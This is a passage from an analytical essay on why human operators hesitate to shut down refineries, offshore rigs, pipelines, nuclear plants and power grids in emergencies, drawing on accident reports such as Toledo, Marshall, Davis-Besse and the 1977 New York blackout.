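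The investigators who wrote those reports may have been right that other actions would have worked. Part of their job is to find alternatives so that a plant doesn't keep having avoidable shutdowns. But they wrote with hindsight. An operator has to decide during the upset, without knowing whether a gentler remedy will work in time.

This case is limited as evidence because the plant is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the account, and because the center chose the case to illustrate a weak safety culture. The account also gives no timeline. If the reaction ran away within a minute or two, the operator may have been confused as well as reluctant.

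### A day of upsets near Toledo

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two BP employees, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), some of the refinery's operating procedures gave qualified operators "full authority" to shut a unit down in unsafe conditions. Some operations staff told investigators they felt able to stop work, and some had done so before.

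They did not always act as if they had that authority. That morning a relief valve in the naphtha hydrotreater, a unit that treats a light, flammable liquid, was opening and closing so violently that it shook the pipes around it. An operator outside radioed, "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this," and asked for someone's approval to isolate the valve. At 7:48 am operators asked to route the flow around the shaking equipment, but the refinery coordinator in the control room did not agree until 7:55. A leak had started a minute earlier, and the operators could no longer reach the bypass valve. At 8:12 a small pipe broke off, and staff shut down the hydrotreater.

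The people nearest the equipment had recognised the danger and were asking for action. They behaved as though they needed permission, whether or not the procedures required it. Nobody mentioned blame or lost output in the radio traffic, so we can only guess whether fear of either made them ask.

The crude unit kept running, although its naphtha now had only one place to go. Pressure in the distillation column repeatedly rose too high, and liquid built up in a connected drum. Between about 3 and 4 pm, refinery leaders and engineers met and discussed shutting the unit down or putting it on circulation, in which it recirculates oil without taking in fresh feed. They decided to do neither for the time being. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the night shift apparently did not learn that either option had been discussed.

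The leaders deliberately chose to keep the unit running, though they had the authority to stop it and time to think. The column was beginning to settle at the end of the day shift, so their decision did not look reckless then. The investigators' account of the meeting does not give their reasons. They may have been thinking about output, the hazards of another shutdown and restart, or the signs that the unit was recovering. Concern for output would suggest they were unwilling to stop, while reliance on the signs of recovery would suggest they misjudged the danger.

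The night shift then made a large change to the mixture of crude oil entering the column, which caused another upset. At about 5:40 pm the drum was close to overflowing into a compressor, which would have tripped the compressor and shut down another unit. To make room, the control-room operators sent naphtha to a gas plant that the day shift had taken out of use. One of them explained, "that way we don't trip the compressor off."

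They did not realise that an open bypass led from the gas plant to the refinery's fuel supply. Naphtha filled a drum that normally held fuel gas and flowed on into the furnaces. The control room told the outside crew to drain the drum as fast as they could. The Morrissey brothers released some of the naphtha onto the ground, perhaps mistaking it for a water-based solution, and at 6:46 pm the vapour caught fire. The night coordinator had ordered the whole refinery shut down at 6:27, when smoke from the furnaces made it obvious that liquid was in the fuel gas. He told investigators this was "a very easy decision".

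He gave the order once the danger was no longer in doubt. Earlier that evening, one control-room operator had considered the situation a "normal upset" and thought "we can get this." The control room logged 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or more than 50 every ten minutes. The investigators regard more than ten in ten minutes as too many for a person to respond to effectively. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said the alarms had overwhelmed and distracted the operators.

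So most of the evidence about the night shift suggests that they failed to recognise the danger. Only the remark about the compressor suggests that somebody wanted to avoid a trip, and it includes no reason. Tripping the compressor would have reduced output, but it would also have disrupted another part of a refinery that was already hard to control.

An earlier incident may have added to the operators' confidence. In November 2019, an operator opened the same valve to relieve the same drum, and naphtha overflowed along the same path. Staff closed the valve before any liquid reached the furnaces. The refinery did not add an automatic safeguard afterwards.

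The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that the refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, adopt a clear stop-work policy. According to the CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 44* (2025), the company has written one with help from the local union and trained its staff and contractors in it. The policy includes examples of abnormal situations in which people should consider stopping. These examples may matter more than the restated authority to stop work, because the night shift already had that authority on paper. The CSB also asked for guidance on recognising when an upset has become too difficult to manage. The night coordinator told investigators that he had "never seen it operate like that" and had no technical guidance for running the crude unit with the hydrotreater down.

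## What happened on offshore rigs and oil pipelines?

The refinery staff at Richmond and Toledo worked close to the equipment that failed. On a long pipeline, or a platform that shares a pipeline with another, the person who can stop the flow may be many miles from the escaping oil and in no danger from it. The earlier arithmetic implies that such a person would hesitate longer. But distance also makes it harder to tell what is happening, so a slow response does not by itself show unwillingness to stop the flow.

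### Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

At about 10 pm on 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum. The disaster killed 167 people. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil ashore through the same main pipeline, so oil could flow back towards the damaged platform and feed the fire while they kept pumping. About 20 minutes after the explosion, a separate pipeline carrying gas from Tartan burst at Piper Alpha, and the fire became far larger.

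Claymore kept producing oil for about an hour after the first explosion. Its installation manager, the most senior person on board, had the authority to stop production, and a senior colleague urged him to. Popular accounts often say he lacked permission or worried about the cost of restarting. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the managers of both platforms for not stopping production sooner, and found them ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own.

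Poor preparation is a different fault from unwillingness, though both can cause the same delay. The Claymore manager knew that Piper Alpha was on fire, and he may have expected its crew to put the fire out. If he had shut down earlier, less oil would have reached the fire. That probably would not have saved the gas lines, which held too much pressurized gas to empty in 20 minutes.

The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had much less time in the 2010 accident, which killed eleven people. On 20 April they were finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas began to flow up it. The rig had an emergency disconnect, which was meant to cut the drill pipe, seal the well at the seabed and free the rig to move away. Pressure readings were abnormal from shortly after 9 pm. Drilling mud spilled onto the rig floor at about 9:40, and gas exploded at about 9:49. Chris Pleasant,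 the subsea supervisor, pressed the disconnect button at about 9:56, but the rig did not disconnect.

Witnesses told federal investigators about a dispute on the bridge over permission to disconnect from the well. The chief engineer, Steve Bertone, recalled somebody calling out that they could not disconnect without the approval of the installation manager, Jimmy Harrell, who gave it when he arrived. Pleasant recalled the captain telling him to calm down and that they were not disconnecting. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain was in charge when it was under way or in an emergency, so people could reasonably disagree in those minutes about which of them had to decide.

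The dispute can account for only a few minutes after the explosion. It does not explain why the drilling crew had let the well flow for most of an hour beforehand. Earlier that evening they had tested whether the well was sealed, and the pressure readings indicated that it was not. They attributed the readings to a "bladder effect", an explanation investigators later rejected, and carried on. The controllers in each of three large pipeline leaks also found a harmless explanation for a warning before the danger became obvious.

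### A night without a leak alarm

The Main Pass Oil Gathering pipeline carries crude oil under the Gulf of Mexico off Louisiana. Third Coast Infrastructure, a Houston company, owns it, and an affiliate, Panther Operating Company, runs it. At about 7 pm on 15 November 2023, a fitting on the 18-inch pipe lost its seal, and about 1.1 million gallons of oil escaped. The oil did not ignite and nobody was hurt.

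In its June 2025 final report, *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that ground movement had shifted the pipe and that the company's safety programme had not dealt with that threat. The Board also found that control room staff had made the spill larger by not shutting the pipeline down.

Controllers watch a pipeline through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from instruments along the line and lets them operate pumps and valves remotely. At Main Pass, the system displayed readings that pointed to a leak but had no alarm for them. According to an Associated Press report in Insurance Journal, the controller began his shift at 6 pm and noticed pressure changes about 45 minutes later. Less oil was leaving the pipeline than entering it, and by around 12:30 am, none was coming out.

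The controller said his supervisor had recommended keeping the pipeline running as the pressure dropped during the evening. When the outflow reached zero, he and his colleagues still decided not to shut it down, because they thought the equipment was at fault. The day shift noticed the trend and the missing output, began shutting the pipeline down at around 6:30 am, and finished by 9 am.

Published figures for the delay differ because they measure different things. The NTSB's "more than 11 hours" is how long the SCADA system indicated a leak without alerting anyone, which roughly matches the time from the leak to the start of the shutdown. The Associated Press says operators failed to shut the pipeline down for "nearly 13 hours" after the data first showed signs of a problem. That figure doesn't match its own clock times, which put the start of the shutdown 11 hours and 45 minutes after the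 first pressure changes and its completion 14 hours and 15 minutes after them.

The pressure had been falling for hours, and the outflow had dropped below the inflow well before it reached zero. A broken meter at the outlet could explain a flow reading of zero, but it would not lower the pressure in the pipe. To explain all the readings without a leak, the staff had to assume several faults, or one fault that affected different kinds of readings. That was possible on a stormy night (gusts reached 48 mph), but it should have become less convincing as the evening went on.

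The Board attributes the failure to shut down to the controller's uncertainty about the accuracy of the data. Its statement of probable cause does not mention commercial pressure. The supervisor's advice could have had a separate effect, since a controller who overrules a supervisor and is wrong takes the blame alone. But the advice was also an opinion about the readings from someone who presumably knew the system, and the controller's account does not distinguish fear of blame from trust in that opinion.

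### What the company stood to lose

On 5 January 2026, the US Department of Transportation announced a proposed civil penalty of $9,622,054 against Panther, the largest ever proposed in a pipeline safety case. The department's pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), normally issues a total of $8 million to $10 million in fines a year, according to the trade magazine Offshore (2026). The regulator alleges that the company did not establish proper emergency procedures, assess the risks adequately or maintain the pipeline properly. Third Coast said it believed some of the allegations were inaccurate and went beyond precedent.

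Bill Caram, director of the campaign group Pipeline Safety Trust, said the fine was less than 3% of the company's estimated annual earnings and too small to deter. At 3%, the fine would equal about eleven days of earnings, with the whole company earning roughly $0.9 million a day. The spill caused an estimated $30 million in damage.

Given these figures, the company's financial interest does not easily explain the delay. Stopping one pipeline overnight to check the readings would probably have cost a fraction of one day's earnings, far less than the damage and the fine, so the company should have wanted a shutdown even if a leak was unlikely. Caram's complaint about deterrence may still be right for maintenance and hazard surveys, which cost money every year whether or not a pipe breaks.

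A penalty on Panther affects the controller only if the company changes what it rewards or punishes. The Board's findings do not show what he expected to happen to him if he stopped the pipeline unnecessarily.

### Eight alarms in San Pedro Bay

Controllers in California did have leak alarms, but they took about as long to shut their pipeline down for good. The San Pedro Bay Pipeline runs 17 miles from the offshore oil platform Elly to a pump station in Long Beach. In January 2021, two container ships dragged their anchors across it in a storm. Nobody told the operator, Beta Offshore, and cracks grew in the damaged steel until the pipeline began to leak on 1 October. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) reconstructs the next 14 hours almost minute by minute.

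Beta's emergency procedure told controllers, in bold red letters, to shut the pipeline down if they suspected a leak or the detection system indicated one. A shutdown meant closing valves to isolate the line as well as stopping the pumps. The controllers stopped the pump eight times but restarted it after each of the first seven.

| Pump started | Leak alarm | Pump stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Already running | 4:10 pm | 5:10 pm |
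| 5:40 pm | 5:52 pm | 5:53 pm |
| 7:03 pm | 7:15 pm | 7:42 pm |
| 8:29 pm | 8:39 pm | 8:43 pm |
| 9:12 pm | 9:23 pm | 9:24 pm |
| 9:44 pm | 10:01 pm | 10:33 pm |
| 11:15 pm | 11:30 pm | About 2:20 am |
| 5:11 am | 5:28 am | 6:04 am |

The alarm came back 10 to 17 minutes after every restart. The controllers had reasons to think it was false. That afternoon a faulty separation tank had let so much water into the pipeline that the mixture was about 50% water instead of the usual 0.5%, and they assumed the water was upsetting the readings. They had also received repeated alarms about lost communication with the shore. The day controller said he had been "thinking that it was just a regular loss of communication", which he said happened all the time. The Board checked the records and found no correlation between the communication alarms and the leak alarms.

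The detection system also wrongly placed the leak at "Mile 0", on the platform itself, when the oil was escaping from the underwater part of the line. A field operator repeatedly checked the equipment on the platform and the pipe down to the waterline and found nothing wrong. Each check made a false alarm seem more likely, although nobody had looked at the underwater section.

The crew did collect better evidence. They switched flow meters and rebooted the detection system. Between about 12:20 and 2:20 am, they manually compared the meter readings at the two ends of the line and found that some 16 to 20 barrels an hour were going missing. They then stopped the pump and sent a boat along the route. Its crew searched the dark sea with a spotlight and flashlights, and tried to smell oil. At 5:10 am they reported finding nothing, and a minute later the night controller restarted the pump.

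This is the hardest decision of the night to defend, because the controller acted on the weaker evidence. The hand calculation was a direct measurement of missing oil, while failing to see oil on dark water is weak evidence that there is none. The boat went out again in daylight and, at about 8:09 am, found a slick a mile and a half long.

About 588 barrels (25,000 gallons) escaped. The spill was much smaller than the one at Main Pass, but the damage and clean-up cost an estimated $160 million. PHMSA calculated that about 34 barrels had leaked in the five minutes after the first alarm, so a prompt shutdown would have prevented most of the spill.

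The Board blames poor training for the delay. Beta's controllers had no formal training to help them fully understand the leak detection system, and the company could not show that it had practised an emergency shutdown of the pipeline in the previous five years. The day controller had also slept only about two hours before his shift, although the investigators saw no sign of impairment in his response to the alarms.

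Lost output is a poor explanation for what the controllers did. The pump was off for almost seven of the 14 hours between the first alarm and the final stop. Twice, the controllers stopped it within a minute of an alarm, which people desperate to keep oil moving would not have done. They seem to have regarded stopping as a normal part of troubleshooting, but they failed to leave the pump off and treat the leak as real.

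### "Or else I'm leaking"

The third leak was in Marshall, Michigan, on a pipeline that Enbridge operated from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. It released about 843,000 gallons of crude oil into wetlands and the Kalamazoo River. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and by July 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) quotes control room recordings in which one operator raised the possibility of a leak while he was still pumping.

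The pipe broke at 5:58 pm on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Within five minutes the operator received several alarms, including one for a severe leak. The analyst who interpreted the leak detection system attributed them to column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms when liquid does not completely fill a pipe. The leak alarm then cleared, as such alarms do when the flow stops, and the staff lost interest in it. The pipeline stayed shut for ten hours, as scheduled. The operator who took over that evening said nobody had told him about the alarms.

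The operator restarted the line at about 4:04 am. Leak alarms returned within minutes, and the pressure beyond Marshall stayed close to zero. Enbridge required operators to shut the pipeline down if they could not clear a column separation within ten minutes. After ten minutes, a shift lead and the analyst on duty told him to keep pumping. Another operator pointed out a draft procedure that allowed more time if the pipe needed refilling, and a second shift lead calculated that refilling it would take about 20 minutes.

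While he waited, the operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal in Sarnia, Ontario, that the line must have drained during the shutdown, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." By about 5 am, oil was entering the pipeline at roughly 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart, and the shift lead told the operator to stop.

At 6:35 am the staff phoned the supervisor on call. He said they could either treat the alarms as a leak or treat them as column separation and try again. The analyst said the leak alarm was "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, because the staff had assumed column separation to explain the alarms and then used it as a reason to disregard them. The supervisor concluded, "To me it sounds like you need to try again and monitor it."

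The Sarnia operator could hardly believe that they were going to restart. He told investigators that he had suggested a leak to both shift leads and the analyst, but that the analyst had dismissed the idea and he had been too busy to pursue it. The second attempt ran from 7:20 to 7:52 am. Just before his shift ended, the operator in Edmonton said that it looked like a leak to him and that "something about this feels wrong."

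The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill. If the staff had left the pipeline shut after the planned stop, the spill might have been about 160,000 gallons. The restarts were meant to test the staff's diagnosis, but if the diagnosis was wrong, the test would do most of the damage. The earlier argument for waiting assumed that a real danger might not cause harm before a check was finished, but at Marshall any real leak was certain to cause harm during the check.

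Reports from outside the control room were a safer source of information. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about a strong smell of gas or oil since 9:25 pm, more than six hours before the first restart. Firefighters searched and found nothing. The control room didn't hear about the oil until 11:17 am, from a gas company worker who had seen it on the ground. It began closing valves within five minutes. In San Pedro Bay, too, a passing vessel had reported an oil slick to the Coast Guard at 6:30 pm, but nobody told Beta.

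### Did the cost of stopping make controllers demand more proof?

In all three cases, the Board attributed the delay mainly to controllers who misread or distrusted the data. Its findings on Main Pass and San Pedro Bay identify no controller who kept pumping because he feared a reprimand or lost output, and neither fear comes up in the overnight conversations quoted from Marshall.

Misreading the data is enough to explain much of the delay. If the day controller in San Pedro Bay thought a leak was almost impossible, he would have kept pumping even if he had been willing to stop for a very small chance of one.

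The operator in Edmonton did suspect a leak. He named it as one of two explanations, so he presumably thought there was a substantial chance of one. Suppose that keeping the line shut for an inspection would have cost Enbridge $1 million, an invented figure. The clean-up cost $767 million, so keeping the line shut would have been in the company's financial interest if the chance of a leak was above about 0.13%. The supervisor also mentioned a leak as a possibility but still recommended a restart. Either he thought a leak was extremely unlikely, or he wanted much more proof than the company's own interests justified.

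But it is unclear why he would have wanted more proof. He may have been thinking of late deliveries, or of the embarrassment of reporting a leak that did not exist. He may also have relied on the analyst, who was supposed to be the expert and had told him that the alarm was false. The operator was following instructions from people senior to him, so his actions are better evidence of deference than of fear about the consequences of a shutdown.

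Declaring a leak is a bigger step than stopping a pump, because the company then has to isolate the line, notify the authorities and send people out to look for oil. Someone who does that over a faulty reading has made a much more visible mistake than someone who stops a pump for half an hour. The controllers in San Pedro Bay stopped the pump readily, and the staff in Edmonton twice shut down the line they had restarted. If the risk of personal consequences affected any of these decisions, it was probably the decision whether to declare a leak. That would explain why people kept stopping and restarting, but so would a sincere belief that the alarms were false.

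The cases also do not settle whether distance makes people slower to shut a system down. The controllers were far from the oil and in no danger from it, but they could not see or smell it. The Michigan residents who smelled it and called for help had both better evidence than the controllers and more to lose, so either could explain why they acted.

Like the disasters Rasmussen drew on, these three leaks cannot show how people usually behave, because controllers who stop a pipeline promptly rarely appear in accident reports. Colonial Pipeline's quick shutdown during a 2021 cyberattack did become famous, but for reasons other than its speed.

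## What happened in nuclear plants and power grids?

In the three pipeline leaks, most of the controllers doubted that any oil was escaping, but operators have also hesitated when they knew something was wrong. On the night of 9 June 1985, the staff of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio knew within ten minutes that they had lost their normal means of cooling the reactor, yet their supervisor put off an emergency measure that would have kept the plant shut for days. In 1977, the operator running New York's power system knew that his lines were overloaded, but he did not disconnect customers when a colleague urged him to.

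### Twelve minutes without feedwater

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. At Davis-Besse, water from the reactor carried this heat to two steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water called feedwater. Without fresh feedwater, the generators could boil dry in as little as five minutes. The reactor would then heat up and lose water through its relief valves until too little was left to cover the fuel.

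The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) combines staff interviews with the plant's automatic records.

| Time (am) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:35:00 | One of the two main feedwater pumps stops |
| 1:35:30 | The reactor trips automatically |
| About 1:40 | The other main pump, short of steam, stops delivering water |
| 1:41:08 | An operator tries to start the emergency feedwater system and presses the wrong buttons |
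| 1:41:31 and 1:41:44 | The two emergency pumps trip |
| 1:42 | The shift supervisor corrects the error, but two valves stay shut |
| 1:44 | Staff leave the control room to open valves and restart pumps by hand |
| 1:48:51 | Both steam generators are "dry" as the emergency procedure defines it |
| 1:51:30 | A small electric pump begins to deliver water |
| 1:53:22 | The first emergency pump delivers a significant flow |
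| About 2:00 | The plant is stable |

The staff had another way to cool the reactor, called "feed and bleed". They could lock open valves on the reactor's own cooling system, let hot water escape into the containment building and pump in cold water to replace it. The escaping water is radioactive, so even if the method worked, the plant would have had to stay shut for days of cleaning.

The reactor had already shut down, so the supervisor was deciding whether to take a further protective action. His choice still resembled a decision to shut down, because he had to weigh a certain, expensive loss against a danger that might go away.

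A control-room operator twice suggested feed and bleed. The operations superintendent told the supervisor by phone to prepare for it if an emergency pump was not supplying water within a minute. The supervisor kept waiting for the people who had gone into the plant.

### Why the supervisor waited

The investigators wrote that he "appreciated the economic consequences" of feed and bleed. They concluded that he was reluctant to release the coolant because of the clean-up and long shutdown that would follow, and that this influenced his decision. When they asked why he had waited, he called feed and bleed "a pretty drastic step" and said, "I didn't want to do it prematurely." He wanted to wait until the procedures required it.

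The plant had reached that point, but he did not know it. The procedure called for feed and bleed once both steam generators were dry, and one sign was a water level below 8 inches. The control-room gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, so nobody could read 8 inches on it accurately. The computer display that should have shown the trend was out of service. He also believed feedwater was about to return.

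Cost was therefore one of several reasons for the delay, and it is hard to say how much it mattered. The supervisor did not mention money in his quoted answer, and he may have been as worried about releasing radioactive water as about lost output. But Davis-Besse is better evidence than the refinery and pipeline cases that the cost of a protective action can delay it, because the investigators drew that conclusion themselves after questioning the person who made the decision.

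The company would have borne most of the consequences. The Davis-Besse supervisor seems to have been thinking about what would happen to the plant, whereas the operator at the unnamed chemical plant had feared that investigators would criticise him. The two concerns can overlap, since staff at Davis-Besse told the investigators that they worried about losing their jobs if the regulator recommended keeping the plant closed.

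The plant recovered while he waited. The assistant shift supervisor connected the small electric pump, and water reached a steam generator less than three minutes after both generators had met the definition of dry. The reactor coolant peaked at about 592°F, roughly 40 degrees above its normal temperature after a trip, and then cooled quickly. There was no major damage and no abnormal release of radioactivity. The earlier argument for waiting is stronger here than for the pipelines, because the staff were using the time to remove the danger as well as to learn about it.

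The supervisor may still have had less time than he thought. Staff and managers believed that they had 30 minutes before they needed to act to keep the fuel covered. They based this on the company's own analyses, but in every case where the analysts predicted success, they had assumed that the electric pump would be available. The company had disconnected that pump in January because its pipes ran through the emergency pump rooms and might burst. Other operators had needed 15 to 20 minutes to walk through the steps for putting it into service. The assistant shift supervisor did it in about four. (The analysts had also assumed that the plant was at full power and had lost its outside electricity, so the real margin may have been wider than their figures suggest.)

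The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), a chapter from a training course, gives an estimated probability of about 1 in 210 for the most likely sequence leading to core damage, given what failed that night. That sequence includes a failure of feed and bleed, and the chapter notes that the supervisor's hesitancy could have led to one.

### The colleague who acted early

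The operator who pressed the wrong buttons had not hesitated. He saw the water falling in the steam generators and knew that the emergency feedwater system would soon start automatically. Davis-Besse trained its operators to start such a system by hand when they expected it to start anyway, which one of them described as preventive medicine. He got the shift supervisor's permission and went to the panel.

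The panel had five pairs of buttons at knee height, behind the main console. He needed the fourth pair from the top, for low water level, but pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure. The system responded as though both steam generators had a broken steam line, and closed the valves that would have let emergency feedwater in. The supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later, but the valves would not reopen from the control room.

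The operator had never started the system by hand, and he said he had not been specially trained to do so. Five months earlier, the company had told the regulator that the buttons needed improvement. His early action made the emergency worse but did not cause all of it. The investigators thought the mistake would have done little harm if the valves had worked properly, and the two emergency pumps also tripped. A person who knows that a hurried action may go wrong has a good reason to wait. The formula for the stopping threshold leaves this reason out because it assumes that anyone who decides to stop a process will do so correctly.

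### New York, 13 July 1977

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. If a power company cannot bring in enough power, its operator can disconnect some customers, which engineers call load shedding, so that the lines serving everyone else do not overload and fail. Shedding load needlessly leaves some customers without power for no benefit, but failing to do it when necessary can black out the whole system.

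Con Edison supplied New York City and most of neighbouring Westchester County, and it depended heavily on lines that brought in power from elsewhere. On 13 July 1977, lightning struck two of its major lines at 8:37 pm and two more at 8:55 pm. Faults in the protective equipment made the losses worse. After the second strike, one of the remaining lines was carrying 1,356 megawatts (MW), a third more than its rating for a short emergency. The company's procedure gave the operator five minutes to reduce such an overload, but he did not try to disconnect any customers for about 28 minutes.

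According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978), the operator instead adjusted a transformer to reduce the flow on one line, and asked for help with another from the New York Power Pool, which coordinated the state's electricity companies. The pool's senior dispatcher asked Con Edison several times to shed load. At 9:09 pm the operator ordered a voltage reduction, which lowers demand slightly without disconnecting anyone.

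The operator was also on the telephone to his supervisor, who was at home, and suggested opening the overloaded line, which would have made the shortage worse. The supervisor told him to reduce the voltage instead, and had to ask again about four minutes later. The reduction took five minutes and covered only about 150 MW of the roughly 1,200 MW shortage. During the call, neither the pool nor the neighbouring Long Island company could reach the operator.

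At 9:19 pm another overloaded line failed, probably because it had heated up and sagged into a tree. The supervisor ordered load shedding about a minute later, but the operator took almost four minutes to attempt it. "But Charlie, on the 4 kV, where can I cut it out?" he asked, referring to part of the local network. When he pressed the buttons, they had no effect, apparently because he had turned the master switch the wrong way. Con Edison lost its last connections to other companies at 9:29 pm, and by 9:36 pm the whole system was down. More than 8 million people lost power for 5 to 25 hours.

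### Did he hold back or lose his way?

The federal staff listed the operator's failure to shed load, despite "repeated advice or directives" from the pool, among the immediate causes of the blackout. It is less clear why he delayed.

The operator hesitated partly because he did not understand the situation. Until about 9:08 pm, he did not know that Con Edison had lost a major connection to the west. The pool's dispatcher knew, and apparently assumed the operator did too. After that, ignorance is a weaker explanation. The operator had about eleven minutes before the next line failed, and company procedures did not require him to consult anyone.

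The federal staff wrote that he "managed to transfer decisionmaking responsibility to his supervisor", who was badly placed to take it. He might have done this because he feared blame for cutting off thousands of homes, or because he felt overwhelmed. The staff did not mention fear of blame, angry customers or lost sales in their minute-by-minute account. Two details suggest confusion more than timidity. The operator was willing to open a major line, which would have been a drastic step, and he could not work the load-shedding controls even when directly ordered to use them.

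His supervisor shares responsibility for the delay. He asked for a voltage reduction first and ordered load shedding only at about 9:20 pm. By then the operator had given him a muddled account of which lines were still working.

The case for cutting load was strong, even allowing for uncertainty. Closing the 1,200 MW gap would have meant disconnecting about a fifth of the demand. If a needless cut had lasted an hour, the average customer would have lost about 12 minutes of supply. After the collapse, half of Con Edison's customers were without power for more than 17 hours. Counting only lost hours of supply, and not the looting and arson that followed the blackout, cutting load was justified if the chance of collapse was above about 1%.

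The operator on Long Island acted more decisively. His company had already shed some load by 9:22 pm, when he cut the connection through which it was sending Con Edison 520 MW. The pool approved, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff considered the decision prudent, because a collapse in New York might have brought down Long Island too. But his choice was also easier, because the customers who would suffer from it were Con Edison's.

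Con Edison faced a similar emergency on 26 September. *Con Edison Averts Wide Blackout By Cutting Power in Westchester* (1977), a news report from the next day, describes how the company lost nearly 40% of its power supply, apparently to lightning. It quickly reduced the voltage, started reserve generators and deliberately disconnected 80,000 customers. Another 50,000 lost power, but nearly everyone had it back within an hour.

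Con Edison's staff had strong reasons to act faster the second time. They had seen what could happen when operators didn't cut load, and Time's *Will the utility see the light?* reported that federal investigators had publicly faulted the company for not shedding enough in time. In the earlier formula, the blackout had raised the expected blame for a missed stop. But after July, Con Edison also began improving its training, control-room displays and load-shedding controls, so the quick response in September could reflect better preparation, greater willingness or both.

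City and state investigators suspected that money played a part in the July blackout, suggesting that Con Edison had neglected reliability because its finances were tight or it wanted to increase shareholder returns. The federal staff instead blamed complacency at all levels of the company. Financial pressure could explain why the company was poorly prepared, but it is not evidence that the operator was thinking about money when he failed to disconnect customers.

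### Rules that anticipate hesitation

The Davis-Besse investigators thought the supervisor's behaviour reflected "a natural reluctance on the part of operators" to take any action that could mean a long shutdown or other major economic loss. They expected that operators would discuss every alternative first, and recommended that procedures for such actions give precise, clear instructions. They also warned that operators at other plants might delay feed and bleed. This conclusion is plausible, but it is a broad one to draw from one night at one plant.

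In *Transmittal of NUREG-1154 Regarding the Davis-Besse Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater* (1985), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told other nuclear plants to use the investigators' work in staff training. The letter named poor care of equipment as the underlying cause of the event and did not mention reluctance. But more than twenty years later, the commission's training chapter still required trainees to explain why a supervisor might be reluctant to use feed and bleed.

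After the New York blackout, the federal staff considered a device that would automatically disconnect a dangerously overloaded line after five minutes. It would mainly protect the equipment, but they thought it might also "motivate the operator" to act before time ran out. An operator who knows the line will trip anyway gains little by waiting. But losing a major line could make a shortage worse, so the device would help only if the deadline led the operator to shed load first.

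The clearest official statement about fear of blame followed another blackout, on 14 August 2003, when a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that timely load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers, would have kept the blackout from spreading beyond northern Ohio. The task force recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, and it wanted officials to state publicly that shedding load was not a sign of operator failure.

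The task force feared that companies and individual operators would otherwise hesitate. In Ohio in 2003, the operators at FirstEnergy, the local electricity company, had not noticed that their alarm software had failed and did not realise how close their system was to collapse, so hesitation does not explain what happened there.

The recommendation also covered only cuts made under approved guidelines, so an operator who disconnected a city on a hunch would still be unprotected. That restriction is sensible, since a blanket promise would also protect operators who made careless cuts, but it means the protection helps only if the guidelines specify when operators should act.

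Companies apparently still lacked full legal protection. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Council Warns Nation Is Unprepared for Catastrophic Power Outage*, a presidential advisory council found that the Federal Power Act, the main US law on the electricity grid, gave grid owners and operators no liability protection in emergencies. The council suggested that Congress extend such protection to them. It was concerned about the enormous claims that could follow a catastrophic outage, not about whether a manager reprimands the person at the controls.

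### Should a manual trip count against the plant?

Regulators and industry bodies also count each nuclear plant's reactor trips, which engineers call scrams. The count is a useful measure of performance, because a plant with many scrams probably has unreliable equipment or staff who make too many mistakes. But if a manual scram counts against the plant, the operator has one more reason to avoid ordering it.

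The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), through which plants around the world compare their performance, long used an indicator that counted only automatic scrams. Under that rule, a manual scram doesn't count against the plant. Operators even have a small incentive to act early, since a manual scram can prevent an automatic one that would have counted. However, a badly run plant can look better than it is if its operators usually scram the reactor before the automatic system does. WANO has since added an indicator that includes manual scrams.

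The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's present oversight system, introduced in 2000, counts all unplanned scrams, including manual ones, per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. A plant with a rate above three can expect closer attention from inspectors. A reactor that runs all year operates for 8,760 hours, so three scrams give a rate of 2.4 and a fourth raises it to 3.2. An operator at a plant that has already had three therefore knows that one more will take it over the limit, even if the scram is justified.

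People in the industry warned that counting manual scrams could make operators hesitate to trip a reactor by hand. The commission tried out alternative indicators in response, but decided to keep manual scrams in the count. It had a good reason: a plant that often needs its operators to shut it down in a hurry has a problem, even if they always do so in time.

These rules show that experienced people expected operators to hesitate, but not how often operators do. The people who ask for such rules may also have other motives. An electricity company benefits from protection against lawsuits whether or not its operators hesitate, and a nuclear plant looks better if fewer of its scrams count. The evidence of deterrence would be stronger if manual scrams had become rarer at American plants after 2000 while automatic ones had not, especially at plants close to the limit.

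## How common is the hesitation?

To know how often operators hesitate, we would need to count every time someone with the authority to shut a system down saw a reason to do so. That includes the times they shut it down promptly and nobody wrote a report.

### What accident reports leave out

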